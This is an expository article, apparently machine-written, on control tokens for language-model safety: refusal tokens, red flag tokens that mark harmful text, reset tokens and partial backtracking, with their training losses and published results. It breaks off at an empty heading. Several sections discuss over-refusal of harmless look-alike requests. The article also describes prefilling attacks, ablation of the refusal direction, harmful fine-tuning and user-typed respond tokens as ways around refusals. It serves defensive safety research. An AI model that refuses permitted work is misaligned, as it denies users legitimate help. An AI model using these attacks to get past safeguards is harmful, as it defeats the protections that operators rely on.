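# Control tokens for judging safety and recovering from harmful text in language models

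## What a control token is and how a model learns to use one

A language model writes text one token at a time, and nearly all tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A control token is an extra token that stands for no word and that engineers reserve for a function. The model can emit one to signal that a refusal follows, to mark its own text as harmful, or to have the software of the operator (whoever runs the model and passes on its answers) discard what it has written so far. Users normally don't see these tokens. Most proposals to use control tokens for safety date from 2024 or later, and they respond to a weakness in how models learn to refuse. Safety training often shapes the first few words of a reply and leaves the rest nearly unchanged, so a model that gets past those words without refusing tends to continue.

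### From scores to text

Engineers call the pieces tokens, and the fixed list of all tokens that a model can take in or put out is its vocabulary. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, gave their model a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 entries. At each step the network turns the text so far into one number per entry, the raw score or logit. A function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

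$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. Because probabilities always add up to one, raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. The operator can therefore make a control token more or less likely by adjusting its logit, without retraining the model.

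When asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives most of the probability to Canberra and a little to Melbourne, Sydney and other cities. Software then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Ordinary generation never removes a token, so each one stays in the input for everything that follows.

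Because a language model is autoregressive, meaning that its output becomes its next input, it tends to continue as it began. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) paired each of 256 harmful instructions with a refusal and a harmful answer, then measured the probability that two models without safety training gave each successive token of both responses. The probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and stayed high, for both refusals and harmful answers. They call this tendency autoregressive consistency. Their formal definition requires probabilities close to one, and the measured values were well short of that, though a value near 0.5 is already high in open-ended prose, where many wordings are possible.

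### Giving an empty slot a meaning

For each token, a network needs a vector that represents it in the input and a set of weights that produces its logit. Engineers can add these by enlarging the vocabulary, but they often don't have to. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports that many models ship with untrained special tokens, typically so that developers can fine-tune the model later without changing its vocabulary. CodeGemma, a Google model for programming, has entries labelled as unused, which *From Where Words Come* (2026) cites as a known example of under-trained tokens. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) repurposed one such unused entry in each of three open models.

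A control token has no meaning at first. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller and more specialised dataset, gives it meaning through the text it appears with. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) placed one token before every refusal in their training data and another before every ordinary answer. The model learned to raise the refusal token's logit when a request resembled those refused in the data, and to write a refusal once that token stood at the start of the reply.

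The token has two uses. An operator can treat its probability as a judgment and refuse whenever it exceeds a chosen threshold. The token also conditions the text that comes after it. Jain and colleagues illustrate both uses by asking a model when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. With a low threshold, the refusal token appears, and the reply points out that H.G. Wells wrote the book. With a high threshold, the respond token appears instead, and the same model gives a year, as though Orwell had written it. The statistical association between token and text is strong but doesn't guarantee that a refusal follows a refusal token, so Jain and colleagues had a second model check whether the replies really were refusals.

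The second function distinguishes a control token from a classifier, a separate program that labels text as safe or unsafe. As Xhonneux and colleagues point out, the red flag token goes back into the model as input, so it can influence the text that follows.

Machine translation researchers were conditioning text on special markers by 2016, and Keskar and colleagues extended the idea to what they called control codes. They trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, marking the start of each stretch with a code for its source. Given the opening "A knife", the model produced a scary story under the code for horror fiction and a product review under the code for reviews. A person chooses the control code, but with a refusal token the model itself predicts which code applies.

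The other forerunner is the backspace token that Cundy and Ermon (2023) introduced in *SequenceMatch* to address compounding errors. If a model has a chance $\epsilon$ of making an error at each token, its chance of having made none after $n$ tokens is $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which for a 1% error rate is about 37% after 100 tokens. The backspace token deletes the token before it, so the model can remove a mistake and try again. Cundy and Ermon wanted to improve prose and arithmetic and did not address safety.

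*Fishing for Magikarp* notes that some tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, accept special tokens in ordinary input. A user who could type a respond token might be able to stop the model from refusing. Designers of safety systems therefore tend to assume that control tokens are privileged, meaning the operator's software prevents users from typing, inserting or suppressing them.

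### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. The developer supplies prompts $x$ with model answers $y$ and adjusts the network to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Each term shrinks as the model gives more probability to the token that the demonstration has at that point.

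To learn when to discard an answer with a reset token, a model needs examples that contain a harmful opening, but the plain loss would train it to write that opening. Loss masking prevents this. It keeps the harmful text in the example as context but leaves its tokens out of the loss. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) give the model a prompt and an unsafe opening and compute the loss only on the reset token and the safe answer after it.

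Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from comparisons. For each prompt, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. They measure how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer $y$, compared with a fixed reference model:

$$g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

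The loss then depends only on the gap between the two answers:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model should stay to the reference. If training starts from the reference, both ratios equal one and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the dispreferred answer's. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more weight in each update.

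In the reset case, one kind of pair prefers an unsafe opening followed by a reset token and a safe answer to the complete unsafe answer. Both responses share the same unsafe opening, so its probability cancels out of the difference in the formula, which gives DPO much the same protection as masking. Another kind of pair prefers a plain safe answer to a response that resets without cause and then turns unsafe. This teaches the model when not to use the token, which imitating good resets does not directly teach. In early trials, Jain and colleagues found that they still needed SFT to get the refusal behaviour they wanted, so DPO does not seem to replace it.

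KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ give every token the same probability, and it grows when $p$ gives substantial probability to tokens that are unlikely under $q$. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from an objective that rewards good answers and subtracts $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. Xhonneux and colleagues include the divergence directly in their loss, so that the model learns the red flag token while its distribution over ordinary text stays close to the original. Computing the divergence at each position also shows where in an answer safety training has changed a model's predictions.

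### Safety training that stops after a few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The divergence between their next-word predictions was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so that deep inside a harmful answer the safety-trained models predicted nearly the same next words as their base models.

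In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues forced the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B to start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of instructions that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. A model without safety training can already continue a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by making the refusal's opening likely. The safety-trained models do rely on stock openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

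This leaves the model open to a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. When the attacker supplied five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (the share of attacked requests that yield harmful output, as judged by GPT-4) was 42.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. With forty tokens, it was 57.0%. The shallowness may also help explain why safety training is so easy to undo. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the same model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first tokens.

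Qi and colleagues attribute this to the data, because people who write demonstrations don't normally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Lyu and colleagues add that once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts its remaining words with confidence. The softmax has little slope where one token dominates, so SFT and DPO send only weak corrections to later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead proposes that early tokens receive more of the training signal because every later prediction depends on them. Both mechanisms could be at work, though the theorem of Lyu and colleagues assumes near-certain predictions, which their own measurements only approximate.

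Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) confirm this finding on newer models in *Any-Depth Alignment*. Across several model families, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, 25 tokens of harmful opening cut refusals from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, dropping below 25% at 100 tokens. They counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases, which would miss a model that changed course in other words, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat higher.

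How far into a reply safety training remains effective also depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, mixed with harmless data, and cut the success rate of the forty-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a staged form of DPO that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form at positions 20 to 100. But when the *Any-Depth Alignment* team gave a Gemma 2 model with such deeper training 500 tokens of harmful opening, it still refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Lyu and colleagues argue that depth is the wrong target because harmful text can appear even late in a reply that began as a refusal, so a model has to be able to stop at any point.

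The most encouraging result for control tokens comes from *Any-Depth Alignment*, which inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values at that marker. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out data, clearly better than the same kind of classifier at the last ordinary token. Apparently, the network contains information that an answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it, and a special token is a good place to read that information. However, this marker is useful because of ordinary safety training, and an unused token would need fine-tuning to gain the same property.

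### One request, four tokens

Suppose a user asks for a long guide in which only one step, H, would be harmful. The table shows four schematic transcripts. In the last three, the model has already begun to comply, because of an attack or by chance.

| Design | What the model generates, in order | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | refusal token; "I can't help with this guide" | the refusal |
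| Harm-marking token | harmless opening; start of H; harm-marking token; rest of H | whatever the operator has decided, for instance a standard notice in place of the answer |
| Reset token | harmless opening; start of H; reset token; "I can't help with this guide" | the refusal |
| Partial backtracking | harmless opening; H; backtrack token; H again; replace token; safe substitute for H; rest of the guide | harmless opening, safe substitute, rest of the guide |

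The refusal token comes at the start of the answer, where safety training is already strongest. If an attacker has written the first words of the answer, the model may never emit the token.

A harm-marking token can appear at any point. It doesn't by itself alter the text or stop the model from continuing with harmful content, so protection depends on how the operator's software responds. The software can monitor the token's probability instead of waiting for the token to appear. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can ignore the token, so Xhonneux and colleagues exclude that situation from what their method is meant to handle.

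The software deletes everything up to and including the reset token before it returns the answer. The deleted text remains in the model's input while it writes the new reply, which may help it avoid writing similar text. An operator who streams words to the screen would have to delay them, or the user would read the start of H before the reset. A model can use the backspace token any number of times, but it is meant to use the reset token only once per answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues chose this restriction because it lets them train with standard SFT and DPO.

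Partial backtracking keeps the harmless part of the guide, which the refusal and reset tokens both discard. The version in the table follows *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which the model writes a copy of the harmful text, H, between two control tokens so that the software can identify exactly what to cut. The model gets no training credit for the first appearance of H, but it does for the copy, because it has to reproduce H accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model instead gives the number of tokens to delete. This avoids the copy but requires the model to count correctly.

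## Refusal tokens that come before the answer

The refusal token is the simplest of the four designs, because the model makes one decision before generating any of the answer. William_S (2023) proposed it in *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nearly two years before Jain and colleagues tested it. William_S noted that a model can give refusal a 99% probability and still comply, because its output is sampled at random. An operator can avoid this by refusing whenever the probability of a refusal token is above a set threshold. William_S also suggested a second token for requests that could do serious harm, so that the operator could refuse those at a much lower probability, but warned that anyone with unfiltered access to the model could switch off refusals more easily. The post contains no experiments.

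### The recipe

Jain and colleagues, who work at the University of Maryland, New York University and the bank Capital One, use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers that each begin with the refusal token or, if the answer isn't a refusal, the respond token. With $t$ for that first token, the loss has two parts:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x) \;-\; \sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, t, y_{<i})$$

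The first part is a classification problem. It falls as the model gets better at predicting, from the request $x$ alone, whether the data contain a refusal at this point. The second part teaches the model to write the kind of answer that the token has announced. When the trained model replies to a new request, its overall chance of refusing is

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = p(\text{refuse} \mid x)\, a + p(\text{respond} \mid x)\, b$$

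where $a$ is the chance that refusal text follows the refusal token and $b$ the chance that it follows the respond token. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0, the token would settle the matter completely.

The refusals come from CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman and colleagues published in 2024. It has five categories of request, and only one of them, safety, concerns harm. Humanizing requests are for personal experiences the model can't truthfully claim. Indeterminate requests have no settled answer, incomplete ones leave out details the model would need, and unsupported ones require an ability it lacks. In a variant of the method, each category has its own refusal token, while a single respond token covers all ordinary answers. The model then predicts the reason for a refusal as well as the refusal.

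The main experiments fine-tune Llama-3 8B on UltraChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, mixed with about 10,000 CoCoNot refusals. Some models also get about 1,000 examples of contrast data, which are harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse, paired with proper answers. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two requests. The model should refuse to write a guide to manipulating others for personal gain, but it should answer a question about how to manipulate the Sorting Hat in Harry Potter.

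The test set has 1,379 queries, of which about 1,000 call for a refusal and about 380 are contrast queries. A larger model, Llama-3.1 70B, classifies each reply as a refusal or an answer. Jain and colleagues compared its labels with human labels and found agreement of 91% and 95%, so it disagrees with people on roughly one reply in ten to twenty. These disagreements matter less when they affect two models equally than when the result depends on a few dozen replies.

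### What training with the token changes

Jain and colleagues summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's refusals that were right, and recall is the share of the requests calling for refusal that it did refuse. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

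Here $TP$ counts correct refusals, $FP$ counts refusals of harmless queries, and $FN$ counts requests that the model answered but should have refused. A perfect model scores 1. Because most of the test queries call for a refusal, a model that refused all 1,379 would score about 0.84. The useful range is therefore roughly 0.84 to 1, and a gain of 0.02 is larger than it looks.

The following results are for default sampling, where the software draws the first token according to its probability, without a threshold or score adjustments.

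| Training data | F1 without tokens | F1 with tokens | Contrast queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 0.900 | 0.914 | about a third with tokens |
| Refusals and contrast data | 0.918 | 0.940 | 18.2% without tokens, 13.3% with them |

With contrast data, the token seems to help the model refuse more of the queries it should and fewer harmless ones. Recall, estimated from the F1 scores and the refusal rates on contrast queries, rose from about 91% to 93%, while refusals of the harmless contrast queries fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the drop amounts to only about 19 replies out of roughly 380.

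It is less clear why adding a token should improve the decision to refuse or answer. One plausible reason is that, without the token, the model has to make that decision while also choosing the first word of its reply. Refusals can open in many ways, and some of those openings also suit an ordinary answer. The token gives the model a separate step for the decision, and the training signal for that step is the same however the refusal is worded.

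The token also made the model's decisions more consistent. When Jain and colleagues sampled five replies per query, the model's choice between refusing and answering was consistent 87% of the time with the token and 81% without it. This is a demanding test, because a model that refuses a request with probability 0.9 will make the same decision in five independent draws only about 59% of the time. At 0.99, the figure is about 95%. The higher consistency therefore suggests that the token moves the model's refusal probabilities closer to 0 or 1, though some inconsistency remains as long as the software draws the token at random.

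### Why the harmless look-alikes matter

Contrast data reduced refusals of harmless queries more than the token did. Without that data, the model with the token still refused about a third of the contrast queries, so the rise in F1 from 0.900 to 0.914 must have come mostly from refusing more of the requests that should be refused. Adding about 1,000 contrast examples, a tenth of the number of refusals, lowered the refusal rate on contrast queries to 13.3%.

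Jain and colleagues looked at the reason in a separate experiment on temporal questions, which ask about events after the end of the model's training data. The model should say that it can't know the answer. If the fine-tuning data contain many such questions, each followed by a refusal, and few similar questions about earlier events, two rules fit the data equally well: "refuse if the event is too recent" and "refuse if the question is about a news event". The second rule is easier to learn because it depends only on how the question looks, but a model that learns it will refuse questions about older events that it could have answered. Contrast examples discourage the second rule because they show the same kind of question followed by an answer.

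The model learns when to use the refusal token from its training data, so the token can make its decisions more consistent but can't add a distinction that the examples leave out. A rule learned from one dataset also may not carry over to another. Alagharu and colleagues used XSTest, a separate set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, to test a model trained with the five category tokens. The model refused 28% of these prompts, compared with about 12% of the CoCoNot contrast queries.

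*Refuse without Refusal* splits a safety response into the statement of refusal and the reasons for it, and reports that training on the reasons alone reduces false refusals while preserving safety. A model might refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" because it has learned to associate the word "shoot" with a stock refusal, and this training removes the stock refusal from the data. The refusal token instead ties all refusals to one marker, which may be why it depends so heavily on contrast data to keep the model from producing that marker for harmless requests.

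### Does the token settle the answer?

The method assumes that the kind of answer will match the token before it. Jain and colleagues tested this by comparing the token the model produced with the judge's verdict on the text that followed.

| Token at the start | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | 1,019 | 29 | 97.2% |
| Respond token | 46 | 277 | 85.8% |

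In the earlier formula, $a$ is about 0.97 and $b$ is about 0.14. The refusal token therefore predicts the reply more reliably than the respond token, which is still followed by a refusal about one time in seven.

Many of the 75 mismatches are replies that open with a disclaimer and then answer. For example, a model asked for its favourite food might explain that it doesn't eat and then recommend a dish. The judge is instructed to count a disclaimer followed by an answer as an answer, so such a reply is a mismatch if it follows a refusal token. A user might well find it a sensible response to a humanizing request, and a reader who saw only the first sentence would call it a refusal.

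The judge's errors could also account for a good part of the mismatches. Mismatches make up 5.5% of the 1,371 replies in the table, and the judge disagreed with people on 5% to 9% of replies. The true agreement might be higher than the table suggests, or lower, since the judge can also miss a mismatch by giving a reply a wrong label that matches its token.

Jain and colleagues don't state which of their models produced these counts. The total of 1,065 refusals is too high for the model trained with contrast data, which would have reached only about 1,050 even if it had refused every request it was supposed to. The counts fit the model trained without contrast data, so the agreement rates probably describe the weaker model.

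High agreement alone doesn't prove that the token causes the answer, because the request could have caused both. Testing this requires changing the token while keeping the request fixed. Jain and colleagues do this by varying the threshold, and the reply often changes with the token, as in the question about Orwell. But Alagharu and colleagues show a harmless prompt for which it didn't. They raised the respond token's logit until the model emitted it instead of a refusal token, and the model still wrote a refusal. They conclude that a logit bias doesn't reliably prevent false refusals, because it changes the first token but not the network's internal representation of the request.

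That conclusion rests on one illustrated prompt, with no rate reported. It is consistent with the 46 cases in which the model chose the respond token itself and then refused. The text after the token also depends on the request, so the model can still refuse after a respond token when the request strongly favors refusal. Forcing the token is also a harder test than letting the model choose it. In training, the respond token nearly always followed requests the model was meant to answer, so the model has rarely seen it after a request it would otherwise refuse.

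### Retesting the category tokens

Alagharu and colleagues, who share one author with the original team, tested the existing Llama-3 model with category tokens, using a newer judge, Llama 3.3 70B. The model refused 94.0% of the CoCoNot requests that called for refusal and 11.9% of the contrast queries. These figures are close to the 93% and 13% that the original results imply for training with contrast data, so the measurement doesn't seem to depend much on the judge. The test doesn't show whether another team would get the same gain by training from scratch, although Jain and colleagues also applied the recipe to Llama 3.1 and Mistral models.

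For comparison, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the model, refused only 26.5% of the same requests and 3.7% of the contrast queries. That difference should not be credited to the tokens, because CoCoNot teaches a model to decline incomplete or unanswerable requests, and Meta's model evidently follows another policy. On harmful prompts with adversarial wording, Meta's model refused more often, at 77.4% compared with 20.5% for the category-token model.

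The follow-up also tested whether the network represents the categories separately. For each category, Alagharu and colleagues averaged the network's internal values over the requests and subtracted the average for harmless requests. This gave them one direction per category, a pattern of values that they could add to the network's own while it was writing. At layer 18, the categories formed distinguishable clusters. The directions were almost unrelated to those computed from the base model, with cosine similarities from −0.006 to 0.123, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The researchers infer that training with the tokens created these features.

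The evidence for separate clusters is weaker than it appears. The correct category token was appended to each request, and the values were measured at that final token. Requests from different categories therefore ended in different tokens, which would separate the clusters to some extent regardless of how the network processed the requests themselves.

The practical result is more convincing. A small classifier trained on the network's internal values decides whether to push toward refusal or away from it, and the most probable category token determines the direction used. Refusals of contrast queries fell from 11.9% to 1.6%, while refusals of requests that should be refused rose slightly, to 96.1%. The classifier was also trained on CoCoNot, so the test favors it. Even so, the network seems to contain information about which requests are harmless that the token alone doesn't use.

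Ordinary models have some of this structure without any special tokens. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct internal directions for eleven kinds of refusal, and the choice of which direction to add changes the main way the model explains itself. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise finds separate directions for refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. Adding either direction made models refuse more requests that they normally accept, and the effect was strongest in the Llama model.

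*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) changed only the style of refusals and held the decision to refuse roughly fixed. Khindkar and Povarova gave Gemma-2-9B-IT ten prompts that asked about its own instructions, which it already declined to reveal, and added the direction associated with harmful requests. The model still refused in more than 80% of cases, but its refusals now mentioned danger and illegality. Words and phrases of that kind rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave at most 2.2. Part of the increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which the word list includes.

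These studies suggest that the categories marked by category tokens correspond to real differences inside the model, but that some of those differences concern how the model explains a refusal more than whether it refuses. A model made less likely to emit the safety token might still refuse and give another reason. This needs to be measured separately for each category.

### Predicting a refusal and judging harm

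A refusal token's probability estimates how likely the model is to refuse a request, which is different from whether the request is harmful. The difference is obvious in most CoCoNot categories. For example, a well-trained model gives a high refusal probability when asked to describe its childhood, though the request harms nobody. Alagharu and colleagues call all five categories harmful, but that label fits only the safety category. An operator who treated the refusal token's probability as a danger score would flag people for asking vague questions.

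The safety token comes closer to a judgment of harm, but the model still learns to produce it from examples of refusal. If the people who assembled the data overlooked some dangerous kind of request and paired it with answers, the model learns to give the respond token for such requests. It can also learn to give the refusal token for harmless requests that the data pairs with refusals. Because the token comes before the answer, it can't reflect anything the model goes on to write.

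Research on ordinary models supports the distinction. Khindkar and Povarova describe 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, which found that models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens the chat format inserts between the instruction and the reply. Changing one affects behaviour differently from changing the other. A model with a refusal token predicts it from these later tokens, where refusal is already encoded.

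The first ordinary word often carries that signal too. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 at the start of its replies to harmful requests, since many refusals begin with "I can't". For harmless requests, the most likely first word is "Here", at only 0.26. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a related method that adds up the probabilities of known refusal openings and needs no further training. However, someone has to list those openings by hand, and "I" can also begin a helpful reply. A dedicated token avoids both problems and can indicate a category, but it requires fine-tuning the model.

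*I Don't Know* adds a reserved token to mark uncertainty about facts. Training shifts probability to this token when the model would otherwise predict something false. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* trains models to express confidence in their own answers, so that a system can send questions elsewhere when confidence is low. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need One Single Token to Refine Safety Alignment*, also aim to reduce over-refusal with a single token, but the operator feeds it as a learned prefix into an otherwise unchanged model. Because the model never emits the token, there is no output probability to read.

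## Tokens that mark harmful text

The red flag token can appear at any point in an answer, so unlike a refusal token, it can reflect what the model has already written. Xhonneux and colleagues train a model to emit the token when harmful text has begun or is about to begin. They aim to leave the model's writing otherwise unchanged.

Most safety training teaches a model to replace a harmful answer with a refusal, which changes the probability of nearly every word in the reply. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that such large changes damage the model's other abilities, and that adding one token to a harmful answer is a much smaller change. The token can also work when the model fails to refuse, for example under a prefilling attack.

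### Three terms in one loss

A harmful training example consists of a prompt $x$ and a harmful answer $y$. The training software draws a random position $i$ in the answer, no earlier than a minimum offset $k$, and inserts the red flag token $r$ there. The flag term of the loss rewards the model for predicting the token at position $i$ and at every earlier position back to $k$:

$$L_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i} \log p_\theta(r \mid x, y_{<j})$$

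At each position, the model's input is the harmful text so far, without any earlier flag. A flag probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss at that position, while a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. As with loss masking, training does not reward the model for writing the harmful words.

The after-flag term deals with the rest of the harmful answer. It measures the KL divergence between the model in training, which sees the flag, and the frozen reference model, which sees the same text without it:

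$$D_{\text{after}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y_{\ge i} \mid x, y_{<i}, r)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\ge i} \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

The method preserves a harmful continuation because turning it into a refusal would require the large shift in probabilities that the method is meant to avoid. The term also never makes harmful text more likely than it was under the reference model. The drawback is that a model that has just flagged its own answer will probably continue it.

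The harmless term applies the same divergence to ordinary conversations, with prompt $x'$ and answer $y'$:

$$D_{\text{harmless}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y' \mid x')\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x')\big)$$

This term protects the model's normal behaviour and also teaches it when not to flag. The reference model gives an unused token almost no probability. Suppose that probability is one in a hundred million, and the model in training raises it to 1% in a harmless answer while scaling all other tokens down in proportion. The divergence at that position is then about 0.13. Swapping the two models in the formula would give only about 0.01, so this order penalises stray flags roughly thirteen times as heavily.

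Xhonneux and colleagues used the same weights for all three of their models:

$$L = 3\,L_{\text{flag}} + D_{\text{after}} + 8\,D_{\text{harmless}}$$

Neither divergence covers the ordinary words of a harmful answer before the flag. They also don't cover a harmful answer in which the software reads the flag's probability but the token never enters the text, as can happen with the kind of monitoring used in the tests. The training therefore enforces unchanged output most directly in harmless conversations, where it also matters most because the operator intends to withhold harmful answers anyway.

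### Data and design choices

The harmful examples come from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing attacks and defenses. For each request in the training set, Xhonneux and colleagues generated 32 harmful answers with an ablation attack, which removes the direction in a model's internal values that the model relies on to refuse. They also kept the original refusals. The harmless text comes from 5,000 prompts in Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. The three base models were chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5, which already had safety training and a spare reserved vocabulary slot.

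Thirty-two answers to one request show the model the same harm in many wordings, but they add no new kinds of request. The harmless examples also include little contrast data, because everyday instructions rarely resemble harmful ones. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that what the flag means to the model depends on the data they supplied.

Xhonneux and colleagues tried training the flag only at the sampled position $i$ and at every position up to $i$, and got better results from the second. Training at every position lets the model flag early, but with no minimum offset it also teaches the model to flag immediately after the prompt, before the answer contains anything harmful. The model then partly judges the request, and the flag's probability goes up even when the model refuses. To limit this side effect, they set the minimum offset to 16 tokens for Mistral and left it at 0 for the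 other two models, although another version of their paper lists 16 for Llama as well. A flag on a refusal does little damage if the software only replaces one refusal with another, but it would mislead anyone who counted flags to measure how often a model writes harmful text.

The position $i$ follows a geometric distribution, in which each further token is less likely than the one before by a constant factor. If the chance of stopping at any given token is $q$, the chance that the flag term still reaches a position $m$ tokens past the offset is

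$$P(i \ge k+m) = (1-q)^m$$

With $q = 0.1$, for example, a position 20 tokens into the answer would get flag training in about 12% of examples, and one 50 tokens in would get it in about 0.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a uniform distribution, which spreads the flag over the whole answer, but chose the geometric one. The geometric distribution leaves more of each answer to the after-flag term and less to the flag term. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a harmful answer early, but it gives the model little direct practice at flagging harm that starts late.

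A last design choice is to hide the prompt and the earlier part of the answer from the positions after the flag in about half of the training cases. The model then has to predict the rest of the answer from the flag alone, which it can do only if it stores information about the harmful text in its internal values at the flag. The hiding is supposed to make the token meaningful for later generation. It should matter little to an operator who just reads the flag's probability and stops the answer.

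Xhonneux and colleagues trained each model on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and say they lacked the resources to tune the method's many settings properly. Better tuning might well improve the results, but each new model would need some tuning too.

### Effects on ordinary answers

The trained models scored about as well as the originals on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. Xhonneux and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge replies to 159 harmless prompts, of which 119 were ordinary chat requests and 40 imitated the phrasing of HarmBench. The red flag models again scored close to the originals. A model trained with CAT, a rival method that teaches models to refuse under simulated attacks, scored 4% lower than the original. That difference is about six replies, so this result alone is weak evidence of an advantage over CAT.

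These tests could miss some kinds of damage, such as slightly worse long answers, because multiple-choice questions don't require extended writing and GPT-4o only had to decide whether a reply was the start of a reasonable answer. But the harmless term penalizes such changes directly and has the largest weight in the loss, so a large decline in quality on everyday requests seems unlikely.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tested red flag training on models fine-tuned for another purpose. They store the training in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers can keep apart from the model and add later. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its score from 24.1% to 61.0%. Adding the red flag adapter afterwards gave 62.2%, and adding it twice gave 59.4%. The adapter evidently didn't undo what the model had learned, since differences of one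 or two points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems could easily be chance.

### Harm after a long harmless dialogue

All the training examples were single exchanges, so the flag token might have worked only at the start of a conversation. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues took 50 harmless conversations of varying length and followed each with each of 50 harmful requests. They tracked the flag token's probability while the model answered freely and again under a prefilling attack with an affirmative opening. The probability didn't fall as the conversations grew, up to about 2,000 tokens. In one example, a user asks about a picket line at the State Bar of California and about a climate bill, then asks how to build a bomb. The flag token's probability stays low through the two harmless answers and rises sharply in the harmful one.

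So a long harmless history doesn't seem to keep the model from flagging a harmful request with the token. A long answer that turns harmful near its end is a harder case, because geometric sampling provides little training that late in an answer. In the dialogue test, the harmful answer always came directly after a harmful request. The guide with one harmful step H, from the earlier comparison of four tokens, would better test whether the model can flag harm at any point, but the published experiments include nothing quite like it.

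### Filtering or reflection

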